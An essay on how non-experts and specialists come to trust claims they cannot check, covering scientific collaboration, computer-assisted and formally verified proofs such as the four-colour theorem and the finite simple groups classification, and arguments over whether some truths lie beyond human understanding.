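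Well-prepared debaters, for instance, can answer every objection smoothly whether or not they are right, and Levy expects them to seem more convincing than genuine experts who are not also good at debating. Judging whether experts agree independently is even harder. Scientists have to rely on one another, and a novice would need to know a field well to tell when they do so too much. People who reject mainstream climate science often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. Counting citations doesn't settle the matter, since other scientists may ignore a dissenter's papers either because the work is bad or to defend a shared view.

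Levy concludes that people can use such evidence only to extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones. This works well if they trust the right sources to begin with, but a congresswoman who already believed Weber could have taken the physicists' refusal to read his paper as a sign of prejudice.

Goldman's eclipse example partly answers this, because a person can see whether a predicted eclipse happens without trusting any astronomer. Once she has found some reliable experts in this way, she has reason to trust the people they train and recommend. Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". This method works well for astronomers and doctors, whose successes other people can often see. It is less useful for the Yang–Mills existence problem, since no ordinary event will show whether a proof is correct. A novice would have to reason that mathematicians with good records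 on other questions are probably right about this one too.

Judging an answer may also take less expertise than giving one, a possibility Levy mentions. Collins's second test provides a little evidence for this. The specialists judged the answers from social scientists who knew his work to be poor. But when two social scientists with the same background marked the answers, they ranked all four groups in nearly the same order as the specialists did. Two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, did worse. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 marks and Collins only 19, while the other gave every group between 17 and 19.

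With only two markers of each kind, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, some acquaintance with a field may help more in recognising its experts than a doctorate in a different branch of physics. Levy could reply that the two social scientists marked well because they had already trusted the right person, Collins, who taught them what to look for.

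## How much do specialists check for themselves?

Specialists are outsiders in most subjects, and even in their own field they take a great deal on trust. Physicists almost never repeat the measurement when they use a published value for a particle's mass, and they couldn't repeat every measurement they rely on even if they spent their whole careers trying. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence: holding a belief because others have the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985) introduced the term in *Epistemic Dependence*, where he asked whether such beliefs can count as knowledge.

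### Ninety-nine authors

Hardwig describes a case in which A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has done the work needed to find out whether it is true. Hardwig argues that it is rational for B to believe the claim, even if he couldn't understand A's evidence. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, since people believe far more than they could ever investigate. The more such a society discovered, the less rational its members would become, which seems absurd.

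Researchers are often in B's position themselves. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on how often high-energy light produces particles containing a charm quark. It was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig how the team had divided the work.

| Stage | Who did it | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Building equipment and improving the accelerator | Specialists in such equipment | About 50 |
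| Collecting the data | About 50 physicists | Perhaps 50 |
| Analysing over two million pictures | Five regional groups, one of which did about a third | About 60 for that third |
| Drafting the paper | The few people who had worked most on the data | Not given |
| Revising physical theory if the result required it | Theorists, none of whom were among the authors | Not given |

If all five groups worked at the same rate, the experiment took about 280 years of work and found 47 charm events. One person couldn't have done it, and Bugg expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years anyway. Hardwig writes that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

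Physics teams have since become much larger. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass* (2015), from the ATLAS and CMS experiments at the Geneva collider, has 5,154 authors, and their names and institutions fill 24 of its 33 pages. It combines four measurements, two from each experiment, one using Higgs particles that decay into two photons and the other using those that decay into four electrons or muons.

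| Experiment | Mass from two photons (GeV) | Mass from four electrons or muons (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 126.0 ± 0.5 | 124.5 ± 0.5 |
| CMS | 124.7 ± 0.3 | 125.6 ± 0.5 |

A CMS physicist who had calibrated the detector's photon measurements could vouch for some of the work behind the Higgs boson mass of 124.7 GeV, and a colleague who studied muons could do the same for the 125.6 GeV result. For both ATLAS figures, they depended on people who had built a different detector and analysed different data. They could at least see that the four results roughly agreed, which is good evidence that nobody had made a large mistake. The combined value was 125.09 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV.

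### Who knows the result?

Hardwig reduces such cases to five people. A has found out claim m, and B has found out claim n. C can show that m implies o, but relies on A for m. D can show that n and o together imply p, but relies on B for n and on C for o. E relies on D for p. If there is no other way to establish p, none of the five has all the evidence for it.

D and E may know p on trust, without having the evidence for p and perhaps without fully understanding p. Or perhaps only the group knows p, and no member does. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. He suspects that philosophers will find the second conclusion easier to accept, because it lets them keep the old idea that a knower must understand the claim and have the evidence for it. They could also say that nobody knows p, but then most cooperative science would not be knowledge.

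One objection is that B does have evidence, namely A's opinion. In Goldman's formula for weighing experts, a reliable expert's opinion raises the probability of a claim as any other evidence would. Hardwig replies with a case in which A has evidence for p and another expert has evidence against it. B's trust in A adds nothing to A's side of that dispute. This is true for the two experts, who can examine A's data directly, but B can't, so A's opinion may reasonably change the odds for him. The objection makes knowledge on trust seem less strange, though B still depends on A to have done the work properly.

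Michel Blais, in *Epistemic Tit for Tat* (1987), doubted that researchers need to trust one another's characters at all. He argued that they deal with the same colleagues repeatedly, and those colleagues stop cooperating with anyone who cheats, so honesty is in everyone's interest. This works only if colleagues catch cheats reasonably often, but Hardwig had noted that scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and "something seems fishy about it".

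Other philosophers accept that trust is necessary. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes how trust can ground knowledge, and Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, call it the glue that binds the products of distributed research into knowledge. In *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007), Ronald Giere agreed that a large laboratory can work out things no individual could, but he thought that only the people in it, not the laboratory itself, know anything. If he is right, the first of Hardwig's conclusions is the better one, and most of the 5,154 authors know the mass of the Higgs particle largely on trust.

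### Coloring maps by computer

Mathematicians can't check every result they use either, even though a reader with the right training needs only pencil and paper to check a proof. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Someone else has presumably gone through those papers line by line. In 1976 mathematicians had to decide what to do about a proof that nobody could check line by line.

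The four-colour theorem states that four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. To prove it, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. They listed arrangements of countries and showed that any such smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that a map containing it needs a fifth colour only if some smaller map does too. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

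A mathematician can follow this strategy in an afternoon. The difficulty is the length of the list. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) puts it at 1,936 arrangements. A computer took more than a thousand hours to show that they were reducible. People had to check by hand that the list was complete, using hundreds of pages of diagrams. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, reported an error in this hand-checked part after checking about 40% of it for his master's thesis. Appel and Haken later repaired the error.

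In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to verify the whole of the original proof of the four-colour theorem, but soon gave up. They found it easier to write their own, which also needed a computer to check 633 arrangements of regions on a map. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof based on theirs, which let a program called Coq check both the general argument and the calculations. Most mathematicians had accepted the theorem long before, but the formal proof gave them a much better reason to be confident in it.

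### Simon says

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem had changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning a person could look over all of it and see that it was correct. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because they thought the machine and the program worked properly, which is the kind of reason a scientist gives for trusting an experiment.

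Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them named Simon. At first Simon proves his results in the ordinary way. Later he announces some whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought human mathematicians had come to rely on computers in much the same way.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that an argument can be a proof without being surveyable. A correct argument stays correct even if it is too long to read. On this view, Appel and Haken introduced a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and assumed that whoever did them was reliable.

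Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko is more convincing about what mathematicians know, since a correct proof that nobody has checked gives them no reason to believe the theorem. A computer is a better source than Simon because other people can read its program, run it on another machine or write a different one. Yu and Jia reply that nobody can fully audit the software and hardware involved, and they mention a bug in the early 2010s that briefly let Coq accept false theorems.

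### Ninety-nine per cent sure

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. Hales submitted it to *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

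Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and reported that they were "99% sure" it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, drawing on a book by Kevin Hartnett, reports that they could not certify the proof as a whole. The journal still published it in 2005.

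A 99% chance that a result is right would be enough for most purposes, but mathematicians build on one another's theorems. If a new proof used 50 results, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 61%.

Hales was not satisfied either. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof that a computer could check in full, which he and his collaborators finished in August 2014. Yu and Jia give the proof's length as roughly half a million lines of code, which the checking program expanded into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. They assume a person could read about a thousand such steps an hour. At that speed, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to read each hundred million steps.

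Specialists can follow the ideas of Hales's original proof and many of its details. The formal proof, which nobody will ever read in full, settled the remaining doubt.

### Fifteen thousand pages

Even a proof produced without a computer can be too long for one person to read. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into finite simple groups, as chemists break molecules into atoms. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that each one belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

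Someone who already knew the background and read 15 pages every working day would need about four years to read the whole proof. According to *Mathematicians Complete the Classification of All Finite Simple Groups*, a single person is unlikely ever to review all of it. Each specialist could follow some parts and relied on colleagues for the others, as Hardwig's five people did.

Mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had completed the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but it had an important gap that nobody closed until 2004, as Ken Ono recalls in elDiarioAR's *Por qué no voy a dejar las matemáticas*. The gap concerned quasithin groups, which specialists had believed were covered by a colleague's long unpublished manuscript, but he had never finished it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed over 1,200 pages to close the gap. In the meantime, other mathematicians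 used the classification in their own proofs, many of them presumably without knowing about the gap.

In a 2024 discussion on the Lean community's forum, a contributor thought people had no hope of formalising the classification because the proof is so long, but suggested that AI might soon manage it. In October 2026 Axiom, an AI company where Ono works, announced that it had done so. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to produce about 43 million lines of Lean code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps, and had to prove it another way. If the formal proof is sound, mathematicians were right about the classification theorem for over forty years, although their checking missed at least two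 faults in its proof.

### A proof that did not convince

In the abc conjecture, a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor, and a + b = c. Let d be the product of all the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c. In most cases c is smaller than d. For 4 + 5 = 9, for example, d is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. But for 1 + 8 = 9, d is only 2 × 3 = 6. According to the conjecture, such exceptions are rare in the following sense: for any number ε greater than zero, only finitely many examples satisfy

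c > d^(1 + ε)

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted a proof on his website. It relied on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed alone over many years. Other mathematicians could not understand it. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by very short proofs, in which Mochizuki writes that the result follows from the definitions. He refused to travel abroad to explain his work. Specialists held workshops on the theory in 2015 and 2016, but *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) reports that none led to an understanding of it.

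Three months after the announcement, O'Neil argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that Mochizuki did not yet have a proof, because an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians. This definition is doubtful, since an argument can be correct even if its author explains it badly. But she also argued that the author is responsible for explaining it, which is a sensible rule for a community whose members have limited time.

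In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and concluded that it had a serious gap that he could not repair. Scholze won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, at about that time. Mochizuki answered that they had treated distinct objects as if they were the same and had not understood his theory. In 2021 a journal with Mochizuki as chief editor published the proof, though the other editors said that he had taken no part in the decision. Most specialists still consider the conjecture open, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, while a small group around Mochizuki accepts the proof.

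Mathematicians from Japan, the Netherlands and Canada are now trying to settle the question with Lean. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) gives their position in July 2026, after almost two years of full-scale work. Many of them found it unclear how Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's third paper follows from Theorem 3.11. They don't know whether this is a real gap or they haven't understood the theory deeply enough, so they have suspended judgement. Mochizuki has begun his own formalisation, and his *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) outlines the disputed step in Lean. But a computer can check the step only after someone has written it out in full, and readers say the papers don't do that.

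### Understanding held in common

Publication did not settle the dispute, and Thurston's 1994 essay helps explain why. He thought that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of people who think about the same topic and talk to one another. Their papers support this knowledge but can't replace it. In his view, mathematicians establish that a proof is reliable by thinking critically about its ideas and asking whether these fit with everything else they know, and seldom by going through it one formal step at a time. Few mathematicians could do this with Mochizuki's proof, because hardly anyone shared his ideas.

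In the 1970s Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, although it still had plenty of interesting problems. He thought this was partly because his papers were intimidating and assumed that readers shared his background. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought, and many others took up the subject. This is Thurston's own account, but it is consistent with what happened to Mochizuki's theory.

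Mathematicians who judge a proof by its main ideas can still miss a mistake in the details. Thurston described how experts came to believe that Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was basically correct long before anyone could check all of it. A referee then found a serious gap, and Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to get round it. The experts were right about the main ideas, but they could not have known from those ideas alone that the proof would hold up.

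Thurston also explained the argument over the four-colour theorem differently from Tymoczko. He believed that few mathematicians had seriously doubted the result, but that they wanted to understand why it was true as well as know that it was. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports that many mathematicians now similarly say that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding.

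Proof had become an unreliable proxy for understanding well before AI systems could write research papers. By 2014 a computer had checked every step of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, although no person could have read them all. Mochizuki and a few colleagues said they could follow his claimed proof of the abc conjecture, but other specialists had no way to confirm that it was correct.

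## Are there truths no human could understand?

Specialists understood the main ideas of Hales's proof and of the classification of finite simple groups, even though no single person could check every detail. Some philosophers think there are other truths that nobody could understand, however able or well trained. Their opponents think people can understand anything that has an explanation.

### Cognitive closure

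Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called this condition cognitive closure. By his definition, a type of mind is closed to a property or theory exactly when its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist.

Whether something is closed depends on the kind of mind. Armadillos can't do elementary arithmetic but people can, so McGinn calls arithmetic relatively closed. A problem would be absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Being closed to a problem is also different from being slow or forgetful. McGinn thought that even descendants with much larger frontal lobes would fail to solve the problem he was discussing if they still formed their concepts as people do now.

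That problem is how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people can't form a concept of that property. They can notice their own thoughts and feelings through introspection, but not how these depend on brain cells. When they examine a brain, they find only things with shapes, positions and movements in space, and McGinn can't imagine any such thing that would explain the link to consciousness.

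Scientists also infer things they can't observe, but McGinn thinks this wouldn't help them explain consciousness. They arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining very small versions of ordinary objects, and he thinks smaller versions of what they see in a brain would be no more help than what they already see. They propose new properties only when they need them to explain what they observe, and in his view they can explain everything they observe in a brain without mentioning consciousness.

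This step about inference seems the weakest. Physicists describe the state of an atom by a vector in an abstract space that may have infinitely many dimensions. They took this idea from mathematics, and it is not a small version of anything they have seen. McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind very unlike ours, which formed all its concepts this way, might solve the problem easily. But people already form some concepts this way, so he needs a further reason to think that they could never form the missing concept.

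### Monkeys and nine-year-olds

Other, more general arguments for closure don't depend on consciousness. The most common one compares people with other animals. Rats can't understand what monkeys can, and monkeys can't understand what people can, so it would be surprising if people were the first animals with no such limit. The astrophysicist Martin Rees warns in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* that a full understanding of physical reality may require concepts people aren't aware of, "any more than a monkey comprehends Darwinism or meteorology".

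*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) criticises the view that some truths are beyond human understanding, but sets out the reasons for it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that brains use a lot of energy and our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children, so natural selection didn't favour the extra brainpower. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has some built-in structure, which limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

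The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. The distinction comes partly from his work on language. He argues that children learn to speak so quickly because they are born with structure that guides them towards certain kinds of language. The same structure should make other kinds hard or impossible to learn. *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) explains that he views science similarly. If people have an inborn ability to form scientific theories, it will lead them to good theories in some areas and keep them from finding any in others.

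In one experiment by Andrea Moro, a neuroscientist and linguist, volunteers learned made-up rules that no human language uses, such as putting the word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* says Moro's experiments proved that some languages are impossible for the brain, but the volunteers could still learn these rules, presumably as a puzzle, since their brains responded differently to them than to real grammar. Scientists might likewise get round a limit on their natural way of thinking by using a slower one.

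Chomsky's best historical example is gravity. Scientists before Newton hoped to explain nature as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's law gave the exact strength of the Sun's pull on the Earth, but it didn't explain how anything could pull across empty space. Chomsky's paper *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) takes its title from David Hume's comment that Newton had shown the imperfections of the mechanical philosophy and so restored nature's "ultimate secrets" to obscurity. Chomsky thinks that scientists, unable to understand the world itself, then settled for theories they could understand.

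The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar point to Rees's without using other species. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he observed that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't come to understand Maxwell's equations or general relativity, though they can talk and know a great deal. If everyone were like this, a philosopher among them might guess that some truths were beyond them all, and he would be right, although nobody could tell him what those truths were. Nagel thinks we are probably in the same position.

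Nagel's story is a good answer to the claim that the idea of a truth beyond all human concepts makes no sense, because we can say exactly what his nine-year-olds are missing. But it describes only a possibility, and he would need evidence about our own minds to show that we are like them.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, believes that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any being could explain. Part of his argument comes from computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right instructions and enough memory and time. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that even the chip in his washing machine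 is a universal computer.

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that brains are universal too. An alien's brain would also be a physical object that processes information, so a human brain with enough memory and time could run any program that the alien's could. People can add both, and have done so since they began to write things down.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to Rees from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the aliens are only faster or have more memory, people can understand the same things with the help of computers. If the aliens understand something that people couldn't grasp even with computers, then part of the world has no explanation, and he calls believing this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

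A truth that humans can't understand need not be supernatural. Monkeys can't understand meteorology, but the weather isn't supernatural. McGinn likewise insists that the theory linking brain and mind is as natural as any other, and that it seems mysterious only because of how people think.

In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) asked Deutsch whether a superintelligent alien might fail to teach us, just as a person would fail to teach quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that a chicken doesn't have enough memory. He said a chimpanzee's brain is probably large enough, though, and guessed that extremely fine surgery could in principle give a chimpanzee the knowledge of how to learn language, after which it could be as creative as a person.

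If Deutsch is right about this, chimpanzees already have universal brains. Yet no chimpanzee will ever understand Darwin, because it can't get the program it needs on its own. People could be in the same position with some other theory. To rule this out, Deutsch must also claim that people can get any program they need by learning and inventing, which Turing's work doesn't establish. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch calls his belief that all interesting problems are solvable a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. He holds it because he thinks that anyone who claims a limit should be able to explain why it exists, and that the explanations so far are bad.

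He would answer Nagel that people who can't learn physics because of a brain defect have a hardware problem, which better hardware could fix. But this would also mean that Nagel's nine-year-olds could never understand physics with the brains they have, and a person who would need a new brain to understand something can't, in the ordinary sense, understand it.

A person can also carry out a calculation without understanding it. One contributor to the *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discussion could have learned in kindergarten to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the rules that computers use to combine "true" and "false", without any idea why. In the same way, someone with enough paper could perform every step of an alien's reasoning without understanding it, because they wouldn't know what the steps were for.

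### Being able to ask

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it important that people can ask how the brain produces consciousness, whereas monkeys don't even wonder about electrons. In a 2017 passage that Boudry and colleagues quote, he says that anyone who states a question in order to declare it unanswerable will "raise a topic of investigation", and so begin the process that might answer it.

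McGinn had already answered this in 1989. He described a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as Hume believed human minds do. Such a mind might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but although it understood the question, it could never understand the answer, because it has never perceived an atom and so can't form the idea of one.

Knowing the question doesn't tell people what ideas they will need to answer it. In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch points out that someone in 1900 could have asked how to make as much electricity as people would want in 2000, but nobody would have said that the answer lay in the properties of uranium. People did find that answer, which is encouraging, but Dennett claims only that investigation might succeed. He is surely right that nobody should declare a question hopeless when research on it has barely begun. But his point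 doesn't apply to truths that people have no way of asking about, which are the ones Rees was worried about.

### Tools and colleagues

Boudry and his co-authors raise a different objection, that people who believe in closure confuse two kinds of failure. In one, nobody can ever form a correct theory of some part of the world. In the other, people have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn wanted to establish the first kind. Boudry and his co-authors point out that much of McGinn's evidence, such as how baffled people feel when they think about consciousness, supports only the second.

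One example is the tesseract, a cube in four dimensions. Nobody can picture one, but anyone can work out how many corners it has. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. A reader who has followed this knows something true about an object that no human can picture. Similarly, physicists use quantum mechanics to predict experimental results very accurately, even though they find the theory hard to picture. So if being "closed" to something means only that it will always feel strange, it needn't stop anyone from learning about it.

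Intuition can also improve. Newton explained how the Moon stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and two centuries later Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to planets in orbit. Boudry and colleagues note that each comparison can become the starting point for another, even though all of them are wrong in some respect. Experts in quantum physics eventually learn to sense which results look wrong before doing the calculation.

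The same paper argues that it makes little sense to ask what a single brain can do without help. People build instruments to detect ultraviolet light, which they can't see, and write programs to work out the future climate, which they can't do in their heads. Scientists collectively know every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, though no one scientist does. Boudry and his co-authors imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space, since nothing in their evolution had prepared them for it. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have changed little since then.

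This is a strong reply to the evolutionary argument. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) also argues that people often go too quickly from the fact that biology constrains science to the conclusion that there are parts of the world we can never understand. But the history of science includes only what people did come to understand. A concept that nobody could form would never appear in it, so we should expect a long list of successes whether or not such concepts exist.

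Boudry and his colleagues want those who believe in closure to show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators would ever help. Nobody could show that, since nobody knows what tools people will invent. Nor has anyone shown that every truth can be understood with some combination of them. People can keep inventing tools forever without coming to understand every truth, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 7.

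The appeal to groups also brings back Hardwig's question of whether a group can know something that none of its members knows. Boudry and his colleagues accept that a group can understand what no member does. This may be less satisfying to someone who wants to know why a result is true and can't find anyone who can explain it.

Boudry and his colleagues also accuse McGinn of claiming to know too much. To say that people will never understand consciousness, he must know something about consciousness and the human mind, and why the two don't fit. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) holds that "we can speak of what we cannot know" and that mysteries of nature are facts of human psychology. He is partly right. A fisherman can measure the holes in his net without ever seeing the fish that escape, but he has to know something about a particular kind of fish before he can say that it will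 always get through. The objection is therefore a good one against McGinn's confidence about consciousness, but much weaker against the general idea that some truths are closed to us.

### Three limits

When people say that nobody could ever understand something, they may mean that human minds can't form the necessary concepts, that nobody has enough memory or time, or that nobody will ever care enough or pay enough to find out. These limits need different remedies, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same limit.

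Of the three, only a lack of concepts is cognitive closure in McGinn's sense, and it is the only one that Turing's universality helps to answer. If brains are universal, no idea can require a special kind of alien brain tissue to process it. But people would still have to reach the idea, as the chimpanzee example shows.

Universality does not make up for a lack of memory or time, because Turing assumed that his machine had as much of both as it needed. Deutsch says this himself, and mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ trips, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 10,000 times the present age of the universe. Mathematicians have found much cleverer methods that solve problems of this size quickly, but he is right that other problems are too large to solve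 in the age of the universe. Pinker makes a similar point about the washing machine, whose chip may be universal but would be a poor choice for playing a modern video game.

Deutsch illustrates a lack of motivation with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin. He thinks nothing about the friend's brain prevents him from learning it, but the friend will never want it enough to do the work. The friend might learn it if his circumstances changed, as Deutsch's relatives learned new languages when they had to emigrate. A whole society can also decide that some knowledge isn't worth the trouble.

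Money matters in much the same way. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote that every advance in science makes the next one harder. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect scientists to get bogged down slowly, as in a swamp, rather than hit a wall. They find this reassuring because there would be no definite point at which progress became impossible. But rising costs can stop progress just as surely as a wall would. Suppose each discovery in a field costs twice as much as the one before, and people are willing to spend, in total, 1,000 times the price of the next one. They can afford nine more discoveries, so nobody would ever make the tenth, even though humans would be capable of making and understanding it.

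### A billion lines

Proofs show how much the limits of memory and time matter, because their length is easy to measure. Suppose a mathematician spends ten seconds on each line. A proof of a million lines would take her about 2,800 hours, or nearly a year and a half at 2,000 working hours a year. The 43 million lines of Axiom's classification proof would take about 60 years. A billion lines would take about 1,400 years, so she couldn't read them all even if every line were easy.

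A team of 1,400 people could read the billion lines in a year. Each would read about 700,000 lines and could say whether they were correct. If nobody made a mistake, the team would have checked the proof, but none of them would have followed the whole proof.

She might do better with a summary. If every thousand lines established one result that she could state in a line, the billion lines would reduce to a million, and summarising again would reduce those to a thousand. She could read the last thousand in under three hours, look up the details wherever she was suspicious and trust her colleagues for the rest. Specialists already deal with long proofs in more or less this way, and chunks work the same way. But the method works only if the proof has intermediate results that make sense to a person. She would learn little more from a summary of the computer's part of the four-colour proof than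 that every arrangement on the list was reducible.

Perhaps every very long proof has a short one that nobody has found yet. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that the answer depends on what the proof may assume. He compared pairs of formal systems, each with its own axioms and rules, in which one system was stronger than the other. Take any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. There are infinitely many theorems that both systems can prove for which

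shortest proof in the weaker system > f(shortest proof in the stronger system)

Gödel's speed-up result implies, for example, that some theorem needs more than a billion times as many lines to prove in a weaker formal system as in a stronger one.

A sentence that refers to itself shows how this can happen. Let S be a formal system for arithmetic that doesn't contradict itself. Using a method that Gödel had invented a few years earlier, one can write a statement G in the language of S that amounts to this:

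G has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

Suppose G did have a proof that short. Then S could prove that this proof exists, by going through it symbol by symbol. S would then have proved both G and the opposite of G. But S doesn't contradict itself, so G has no proof that short. G is the statement that no such proof exists, so G is true.

S can also prove G. There are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so a proof in S can check them one by one and confirm that none is a proof of G. But because G is true, any proof of it in S must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. The argument in the previous paragraph is much shorter because it assumes that S doesn't contradict itself, which Gödel showed S cannot prove.

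Mathematicians would have no other reason to care about G, but the philosopher George Boolos found a more natural example in 1987. Suppose that the number 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, the next number has it too. Then an enormous number that Boolos defined in three short equations must also have the property. This is obvious to almost anyone, but in a logic that allows statements about individual numbers and not about collections of them, the shortest proof has more symbols than the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. If the logic also allows statements about collections, the proof is short enough to write out in full.

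So a truth isn't necessarily beyond human understanding just because a proof of it is too long to read. A new idea, such as treating all the numbers with some property as a single object, may let people quickly understand what they could never have reached by counting. For example, anyone can understand why Boolos's number has the property, even though nobody could write the number out in full.

However, the same problem comes back in the stronger system. If a computer could calculate a limit on how long a statement's proof would need to be, it could decide whether the statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement. Whatever system mathematicians adopt, some of its theorems have only proofs too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians can move to a stronger system, but only by accepting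 new axioms they can't prove from the old ones. Nobody knows whether they will always find axioms they have good reason to accept.

### From most people to everyone

There may be physics that no one could follow, but the fact that most people can't follow a paper on Yang–Mills theory isn't enough to show it. Most people can't lift 200 kilograms, and some weights are too heavy for anyone. But most people also can't name the capital of every country, even though each capital can be learned.

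Some weights are too heavy for even the strongest person, and a body can become only so strong. The list of capitals, by contrast, is finite, and anyone who doesn't know one can look it up. For physics to be like weightlifting, some of it would have to be too hard for even the best physicists, and extra training, better explanations, computers and colleagues would have to fail to make up the difference. Anyone who argues from the public's difficulties to a limit on everyone needs separate reasons for both claims.

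The gap between laypeople and experts doesn't settle either of them, and both sides can use it. Someone who agrees with Nagel can argue that laypeople and physicists have almost the same kind of brain, yet some people understand things that others, as far as anyone can tell, never will. If limits vary this much within one species, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the ablest people to have none.

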